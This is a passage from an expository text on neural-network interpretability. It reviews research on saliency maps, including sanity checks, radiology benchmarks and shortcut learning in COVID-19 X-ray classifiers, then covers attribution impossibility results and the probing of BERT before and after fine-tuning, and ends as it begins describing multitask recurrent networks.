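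*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer along the path its activations take. This made conductance much easier to compute on large networks.

Conductance can distinguish networks that integrated gradients cannot, such as the two from the first section that compute the distance between x1 and x2. For the input (5, 3) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 5 to x1 and −3 to x2 in both networks, because its attributions depend only on the function that a network computes. (A distilled student that copied its teacher's function exactly would also get its teacher's map.) Conductance assigns 2 and 0 to the first network's hidden units, and 4, −5 and 3 to the second's.

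So even a correct heat map of input attributions doesn't show which of these hidden layers a network has. Researchers can use conductance to find out, though they should still check its attributions by ablation.

### Heat maps from networks with random weights

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They used a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images passed 95%. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

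Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network.

Integrated gradients fell in between. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the credits were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because multiplying by x_i − x′_i puts the picture itself into the map, even when the gradients are meaningless. The outline of a chest would presumably survive in the same way, which is a problem for anyone who judges these maps by eye.

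*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from a random network's. Its earlier failure on the test is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it seemed.

Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove very much either, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong region. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a newer image transformer's weights changed its maps a great deal. The paper goes too far in taking this to suggest that the model uses the highlighted regions.

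### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

A more demanding test compares heat maps with the places where doctors see disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Other radiologists independently marked the same images to provide a human standard for the heat maps. The researchers tested seven methods, scoring each map by how much its hottest region overlapped with the outline and whether its hottest point fell inside it. They counted only images where the network had correctly detected the finding, so the maps didn't lose points for the network's wrong diagnoses.

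Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap with the target was still about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hottest point hit the target about 30% less often. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, which is roughly what we would expect from such a coarse grid. Its overlap was about three-quarters lower than the radiologists' on lung lesions, but higher than theirs on consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

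Attribution maps could locate a finding poorly even when the network detected it accurately. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of about 97%, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a bad score may come from the network or from the map. This limits the comparison, because maps score well when they highlight the areas a doctor considers relevant, and the network may use other areas. For example, DeGrave describes networks for detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, that relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after they have diagnosed the condition, so it is useless for making the diagnosis. A faithful map of such a network would highlight the drain and get a poor score.

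### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Relying on a chest drain is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but has no proper connection to the disease. Early COVID-19 datasets made shortcut learning almost inevitable. In the one that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, all 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital, and all 408 positive ones came from a public collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

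The network did very well on new images from the sources it was trained on but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the first network's sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. It remained when they trained the network on COVID-19 alone, when they counted only cases with signs that a radiologist could see, and when they used simpler models. One of the simpler models was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of features, fitted to the frozen 1,024-number hidden representation of a network trained only on ImageNet. It had the same gap, so the shortcuts were apparently easy to read from features learned on everyday photographs, before the backbone had been trained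 on any X-rays.

To identify the shortcuts, the researchers made heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the image corners, arrows drawn on the X-ray, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

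The researchers then edited the X-rays to check these suspicions. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 in the positive image (dividing them by about 280). For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds more than the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the log odds sharply.

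The exact figures come from individual images, so the effect sizes may not be typical. But the edits are far better evidence than the heat maps because they show that the markers causally affect the network's output, though not by what mechanism.

The classifier may also have learned some genuine signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also altered markers and image borders. They still conclude that only a minority of the classifier's performance came from genuine signs of disease. Their estimate is plausible but rough, because they didn't measure how much each shortcut contributed.

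Their results also cast doubt on the usual safeguard of testing a classifier at another hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test.

Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness and contrast, are not tied to any one part of the image, so a heat map is a poor tool for finding them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that these two properties alone were enough to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

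### Signals nobody was looking for

DeGrave and colleagues knew that the two sources used different markers, so they knew what a suspicious map would look like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether attribution also works for someone who doesn't already suspect a particular false signal. They built networks with known faults by adding a false signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. The images were knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays used to estimate the age of a child's bones.

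They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to a clean image switched the network's prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if that happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A useful method should score high for the faulty network and low for the normal one.

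| Images | Method | Faulty network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag when it was present, but they also highlighted it in networks that didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. This may be partly because even a normal network can respond weakly to a tag without changing its answer, and a heat map shows relative importance, so a weak response can look vivid. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

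The researchers also compared the two networks' maps on images without any tag, which are all that an unsuspecting engineer would have. They conclude that the methods give no clear warning on such images, but the results for gradients and integrated gradients support this less clearly. On hand X-rays, the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer has no fault-free copy of the network to compare with, and would not know what the difference meant.

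In a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants who hadn't been warned about false signals did not clearly reject faulty dog classifiers with any of the explanation methods tested. Among those who had been warned, only the group using a method that tests for a named concept, instead of highlighting pixels, clearly rejected them. Clinicians' responses to explanations are covered later.

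*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure of how much an explanation reveals about an unknown signal, and argues that some methods may be effective after all. Both sides could be right, since the maps can contain information about a fault that a person looking at them doesn't notice.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods the problem is more basic than flaws in individual methods that a better one could fix. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, and its defining properties are completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that if the features' contributions simply add up, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

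One feature is enough to see the problem. Suppose x = 1, the baseline is 0, and we want to know what happens if x increases slightly. Here are three possible networks:

- F = x, which rises.
- F = min(3x, 2 − x), which falls.
- F = min(2x, 1), which stays the same.

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires the credit to be 1 in each case. Someone who sees only the credit can't tell whether increasing x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features.

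The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as a black image does for an X-ray. Second, the class of possible networks must include functions with bends like those above. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

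Under these assumptions, consider any rule for answering a yes-or-no question about the network's behaviour near x from the attribution alone. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports absence, both measured on the worst-case network. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

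Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

This undercuts a reason DeGrave and colleagues gave for choosing expected gradients, that such methods provably give credit to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. A pixel the network never uses gets zero credit, but the network may also use a pixel that gets zero credit, because positive and negative effects along the path can cancel.

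The theorem covers every possible network, but training might produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests used single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. A radiologist would ask about a whole region, so the results may be somewhat too pessimistic for medical use.

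*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and one network uses the first while an equally accurate network uses the second. A faithful ranking has to change from one network to the other, so it isn't stable. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are often nearly identical, so retraining a classifier could change its heat map without changing its accuracy.

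### Narrow questions with a direct check

There is still a good case for attribution even if all of this is true. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient is always reliable for one narrow purpose, telling whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution can help to confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user already suspects it, tests images that contain the signal, and computes the map for the class associated with it. The false alarms they found are a reason to follow even this with a direct test.

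The most reliable check is to change the input and run the network again. Suppose a change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L times the feature. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random trials will detect this with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials are enough for 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a watermark of ten pixels takes about 20,000. That is practical for a patch someone has already singled out, but searching a whole X-ray would take far too many trials. A heat map is a quick way to choose the patch, and the COVID-19 study used one for this before swapping the markers.

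Many published uses of feature attribution are far from adequate. DeGrave notes that groups who built COVID-19 detectors reported only one to three heat maps each, without medical experts to interpret them. A few maps may happen to highlight the lungs even if most would not.

Medical foundation models, large networks pretrained on many scans and then adapted to particular tasks, probably have these problems too. Pretraining on scans may give a backbone better features, but the shortcut comes from the labels used in the adaptation, and the logistic regression on frozen ImageNet features learned it without any change to the backbone. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, describes shortcut learning as a problem that isn't limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help. It recommends checking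 the images for text, unusual positioning and similar giveaways before training, which doesn't require explaining the network.

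## A language encoder studied with probes before and after fine-tuning

A probe tests whether a hidden layer holds information that the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, whereas a heat map traces a network's output back to its input. Researchers have used probes heavily on BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, meaning it turns each token of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The base version has 12 layers, each producing 768 activations per token.

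BERT first learned to predict hidden words from the text on both sides and to judge whether one sentence followed another. It trained on books and English Wikipedia, without grammar labels. To use BERT for a particular task, engineers add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. Researchers can therefore probe the same layers before and after fine-tuning to see how it affected what BERT had already learned.

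### Training a probe

To probe BERT for parts of speech, a researcher would:

1. Freeze BERT and run it on sentences in which linguists have tagged every word.
2. Record the 768 activations, h, that layer l produces for each word.
3. Train a classifier to predict the tag from h. The simplest one computes softmax(Ah + b), where A and b are trainable weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
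4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

With 45 possible tags, A contains 45 × 768 = 34,560 weights. Some researchers add a hidden layer to the probe, in case the network stores the property in a form that a linear classifier can't read. With 1,000 hidden units, such a probe has about 813,000 weights.

A high probe score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) got a part-of-speech score of 97.5 out of 100 from BERT, but also 88.5 from its input layer, which represents each word without its context, and 83.9 from a copy of BERT with random weights.

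### Control tasks and description length

The random network's score suggests that the probe may be learning much of the task itself. If the activations only identify the word, a large enough probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun, and its accuracy is then weak evidence that the layer represents grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

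They tested ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer added just 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but made the probe far more able to memorise. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

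Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from it.

The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on a control task with random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that a layer can't encode a random task. The objection seems fair, because a word's identity determines its random tag, so a high control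 score partly reflects how clearly the layer identifies words.

Description-length probes measure how much effort it takes to read a property as well as how accurately a probe can read it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the easier of their two methods, called online coding, they divide the labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any prediction, which costs log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per label if there are 45 tags. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label that it considers 50% likely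 costs one bit and a near-certain one costs almost nothing. For K possible labels and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A regularity that the probe can pick up from a few examples makes every later block cheaper, while a list of arbitrary facts stays expensive until the probe has seen nearly all of it.

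Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits, and sending all the labels without a probe would take more than 5,000.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
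| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the real tags have shorter code lengths than the random ones, even though the probe predicts the random tags more accurately. The other method, which directly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results. Both methods also need fewer bits for the real tags at layer 1 than at layer 2. So parts of speech are probably easiest to read from layer 1, and layer 2 is more selective largely because it makes individual words harder to identify.

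Control tasks are still used. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation, and newer studies design controls for the specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a step-by-step reasoning run will let the model succeed when it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their AUC, which is measured from 0 to 1, was higher by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

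*Refit the Probe* (2026) used tasks with a known internal state, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes for odd and even were almost perfect, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the score achievable from position alone. This makes memorisation an implausible explanation for the real probes' scores. The paper also repeated one analysis using a probe with a hidden layer. This probe did slightly better than the linear probe where the linear probe already did well, and no better where the linear probe recovered little.

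### Decodable properties that a network doesn't need

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. A layer can encode a property that its task doesn't require, just as the small network in the first section copied x2 into a hidden unit and never used it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that this happens in trained language networks.

Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one recurrent network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and another on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both networks for tense. The probe scored 82.8% on the first network and 82.9% on the second, where guessing would give 50%.

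Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. The first network's training data here contained no present-tense main verbs, so nothing in the training favored keeping or discarding tense. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter and inserted an irrelevant "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse when the network's representation was smaller, so spare capacity may be partly why networks keep useless information.

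In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, which was not among these networks. They deleted a property from its activations and measured how well it still predicted words. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it and removed the part of each activation list that the probe reads. If the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, an activation list h becomes h − (w·h)w. For h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 2, so h becomes (0.8, −0.6), and the probe now reads zero. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

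The repetition matters because a layer may hold the same information in several directions, as with the backup copy of x2 in the first section. In current work, researchers often delete just one direction, but *Refit the Probe* argues that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test.

Removing many directions could damage the network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

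| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

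BERT uses the parts of speech encoded in its last layer to predict words. A probe can also identify the starts of phrases from that layer with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't make word prediction any worse. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property worsened word prediction, though six is too few to establish much.

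The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word prediction then recovered completely for the 12 part-of-speech tags, which suggests that the procedure had removed little else of importance. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

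When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its original training, accuracy started at 57%, and removing the 12 tags lowered it to 33%. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removing the phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly, by about half a point to a point more than random removal did. So the finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer when the word is visible.

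How easily probes could decode a property from a layer was again a poor guide to whether the network used it there. For hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes decoded it accurately only towards the end of the network. The vision transformers in the first section similarly used the count of objects in layers where probes recovered little of it. However, Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can remove other properties that correlate with the target. Later layers also rebuilt some of the deleted information. When part-of-speech information was removed from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

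### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning might overwrite grammatical information that the new task doesn't need. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, and parsing (working out the grammatical links between words). They then probed each network for the same eight properties. The table shows the scores for five of them before fine-tuning, and the change after each kind of fine-tuning.

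| Property probed | Original BERT | After inference | After question answering | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical relation | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relation between two named things | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

They conclude that fine-tuning does not cause BERT to forget linguistic information, and compare the changes to the variation of about 0.7 points between repeated runs. Several changes are three to six times larger than that, so the comparison somewhat understates them. But all the losses are small compared with the 10 to 40 points that separate most of these scores from those of a random network.

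How much fine-tuning changed the hidden layers depended on the task. Merchant and colleagues measured the similarity between every pair of tokens in the original network and again in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. After training on inference, the correlation at the second-to-last layer was still 0.84. Question answering changed the layers above the seventh substantially, and parsing changed BERT from layer 4 or 5 upwards. Tests that froze some layers during fine-tuning gave consistent results. Freezing the lower layers did little harm to inference as long as the last two layers could change, whereas question answering suffered when only three or fewer layers could change. The networks for inference and question answering changed less on Wikipedia sentences than on text of the kind used in their fine-tuning. Probes that use other text may therefore underestimate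 how much fine-tuning changed the representation for its own task.

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, concluded the opposite, that BERT tends to lose linguistic information when fine-tuned. They used 68 probes for measurable features of a sentence, such as its length, the depth of its grammatical tree and the share of its verbs in the past tense. They scored each probe by the rank correlation between its predictions and the true values. Probes on the original BERT scored 0.69 on average across features and layers, compared with 0.38 for predictions from sentence length alone. They then fine-tuned ten copies of BERT, each to distinguish English sentences written by native speakers of Italian from those written by native speakers of one other language.

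Scores for the output layer fell after all ten fine-tunings, and fell most when the languages were closely related. For vocabulary variety, the score dropped by 0.20 after fine-tuning on Spanish versus Italian and by 0.075 after Korean versus Italian. For tree depth, the drops were 0.056 and 0.014. The model probably needs more specialised features to separate speakers of similar languages. But most of the individual drops were not statistically significant, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the drop for any single feature.

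The studies disagree partly because they probed different tokens. Merchant and colleagues used a small neural network to probe the activations of the words in question. Miaschi and colleagues used a linear probe on a single token, the marker that BERT places at the start of its input, whose final activations often feed the new output layer. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested how much this choice matters by training linear probes on the start marker and on the average of all tokens, in BERT and two similar encoders.

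One of Mosbach and colleagues' probes detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. After they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the probe's accuracy in layers 7 to 12 rose by 4.7 points on the start marker but only 1.5 on the average over all tokens, so BERT had apparently not learned much more about word order. They found a likely explanation in RoBERTa, another encoder they studied. After fine-tuning, its start marker drew on more of the sentence, so it held information that had previously been in other tokens.

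Losses depended less on the probe. After fine-tuning on whether film reviews were positive or negative, accuracy on swapped words fell by 4.6 points on the start marker and by 3.2 on the average. The task is a plausible explanation, because detecting sentiment seldom requires exact word order. But a linear probe can't distinguish information that has disappeared from information that has become harder to read.

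*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) helps distinguish these possibilities. Zhou and Srikumar grouped the activations by label and measured the distances between the groups. Fine-tuning pushed the groups apart even when a linear classifier could already separate them perfectly. Wider gaps make it easier to find a classifier that also works on new examples.

This also explains how the upper layers can move a long way and still keep much of their structure. Suppose the gaps between three labels are 1, 2 and 3 before fine-tuning and 4, 8 and 12 afterwards. The groups have moved far apart, but the correlation between the two lists of gaps is 1. In BERT's upper layers, the correlation between the original and fine-tuned gaps stayed above 0.5. Zhou and Srikumar say informally that fine-tuning changes these layers only "slightly". That seems to understate the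 change, because a correlation of 0.5 allows considerable rearrangement and the measure ignores changes inside the groups. They do not claim to know why upper layers change more than lower ones, but Merchant and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels down from the output.

The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from a test in which Zhou and Srikumar kept the property and the layer the same and changed only the fine-tuning. They probed BERT's last layer for the function of prepositions:

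- The original network scored 87.8%.
- Fine-tuning on preposition function itself raised the score to 89.6%.
- Fine-tuning on a closely related property of prepositions raised it to 88.5%.
- Fine-tuning on parts of speech lowered it to 83.2%.

Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one category, and fine-tuning on it narrowed the gap around each of the 40 preposition labels. Fine-tuning made the distinctions between labels harder to apply to new sentences, even for probes with two hidden layers, but it didn't erase them, since the labels were still linearly separable in the data the researchers analysed.

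The studies are mostly compatible. Fine-tuning preserves most of what probes can detect in BERT. The largest losses are in the upper layers and in distinctions that the new task ignores or merges. Probes on the start marker overstate the gains and probably some of the losses.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuned networks use the grammatical information that survives fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues conclude that it may be present without affecting the answer, citing earlier work in which fine-tuned networks relied on shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share. Miaschi and colleagues argue that it does affect the answer, because their probes were more accurate on sentences that BERT classified correctly. But this is only a correlation, and the correctly classified sentences were also longer. Removing the grammatical information, as in amnesic probing, would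 be a much better test.

### One encoder for five tasks

BERT can also serve as the shared encoder in a multi-task network, so that it runs only once per sentence. He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, did this for five tasks, with a separate output network for each, and rescaled the losses so that no task dominated.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained with the other four | Attention heads needed alone |
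|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98.32 | 98.25 | 41% |
| Named entities | 89.04 | 88.94 | 50% |
| Grammatical relations | 94.24 | 93.84 | 50% |
| Phrase structure | 94.43 | 94.10 | 45% |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 82.93 | 82.30 | 53% |

Joint training did worse on every task, although the differences are small and the difference for named entities is within the variation between runs. He and Choi also trained all ten pairs of tasks, and no pair improved both tasks. For example, training named entities and grammatical relations together raised the named entity score from 89.04 to 89.43 but lowered the grammatical relation score from 94.24 to 94.06.

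To find out why, they looked at BERT's 144 attention heads, which let each token draw information from other tokens. As fine-tuning continued, they multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and added a penalty for open gates. Each task needed only about half of the heads (last column), mostly the same ones across tasks, in layers 5 to 8. The correlation in head use ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across pairs of tasks. Because the rest of the network could adapt during pruning, this shows that the remaining heads were sufficient for a task, but not that the original network didn't use the others.

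He and Choi then probed individual heads without training a classifier. For grammatical relations, they checked whether grammar links a given word to the word that the head weighted most. Before fine-tuning, the best head found the main word of a sentence 96% of the time. Fine-tuning on a single task usually raised the best head's score, but joint training on all five tasks didn't improve scores for most labels and often lowered them. These probes can't memorise labels as a large classifier can, but He and Choi picked the best of 144 heads for each label, which inflates the scores.

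They propose that certain heads are like stem cells, able to specialise in any of several tasks but not in all of them at once. The overlap and the lower probe scores fit this idea, as does their finding that a joint network with half of its heads pruned did about as well as the full one. That finding suggests that the tasks were competing for the same heads while others were barely used.

But none of this shows that competition for heads causes the lower accuracy. All five output networks also take the same 768 final activations as input, and the conflict could arise there. Reserving different heads for different tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because the drop in accuracy should shrink if He and Choi are right and persist if the conflict lies in the encoder's shared output.

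## A small recurrent network that learned many tasks

He and Choi could tell that five language tasks competed for something inside BERT, but not where the conflict arose. In much smaller recurrent networks, researchers have traced almost step by step what tasks share. These networks feed the hidden layer's activations back into the same layer at the next time step, so they can remember earlier inputs.

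In 2019, neuroscientists trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden units on 20 tasks like those given to laboratory animals, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two signals. The units formed clusters that were each active in a particular group of tasks, and disabling a cluster mainly harmed performance on the tasks in its group. This did not show how the clusters performed the tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines that question using 15 of the tasks.

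### One set of weights, fifteen rules

Their network receives 20 numbers at every time step:

- One is a fixation signal, which in most tasks drops from 1 to 0 when it is time to respond.
- Four describe the stimuli. There are two channels, and each gives a direction θ and a strength A as A·sin θ and A·cos θ.
- Fifteen name the task. One of them is 1 and the others are 0.

The network outputs three numbers, one for whether it is responding and two for the direction of the response. A response counts as correct if it is within 18 degrees of the target.

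In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a stimulus that indicates a direction, stores that direction after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in it. MemoryAnti is the same except that the correct response is in the opposite direction. DelayPro and DelayAnti are easier versions in which the stimulus stays on, so the network doesn't need to store the direction.

The activations h change over time according to

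τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + ξ).

Here u is the input, W_rec holds the weights between hidden units, W_in holds the weights from the inputs, b is a list of constants and ξ is noise. The function σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), called softplus, never goes below zero. The constant τ sets how quickly activations change. In the simulation, each step keeps 80% of a unit's old activation and adds 20% of the new value that σ gives. The output is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

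All 15 tasks use the same W_rec. Only one rule input is on at a time, so specifying a task just adds a constant to each hidden unit's total input. For the network, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti therefore differ only in these constants.

### How a constant can change a computation

A network with one unit can show how this works. Suppose its activation h becomes 0.8h + 0.2·f(2h − 5 + c) at the next step, where c is the rule input and f sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 10 to 10.

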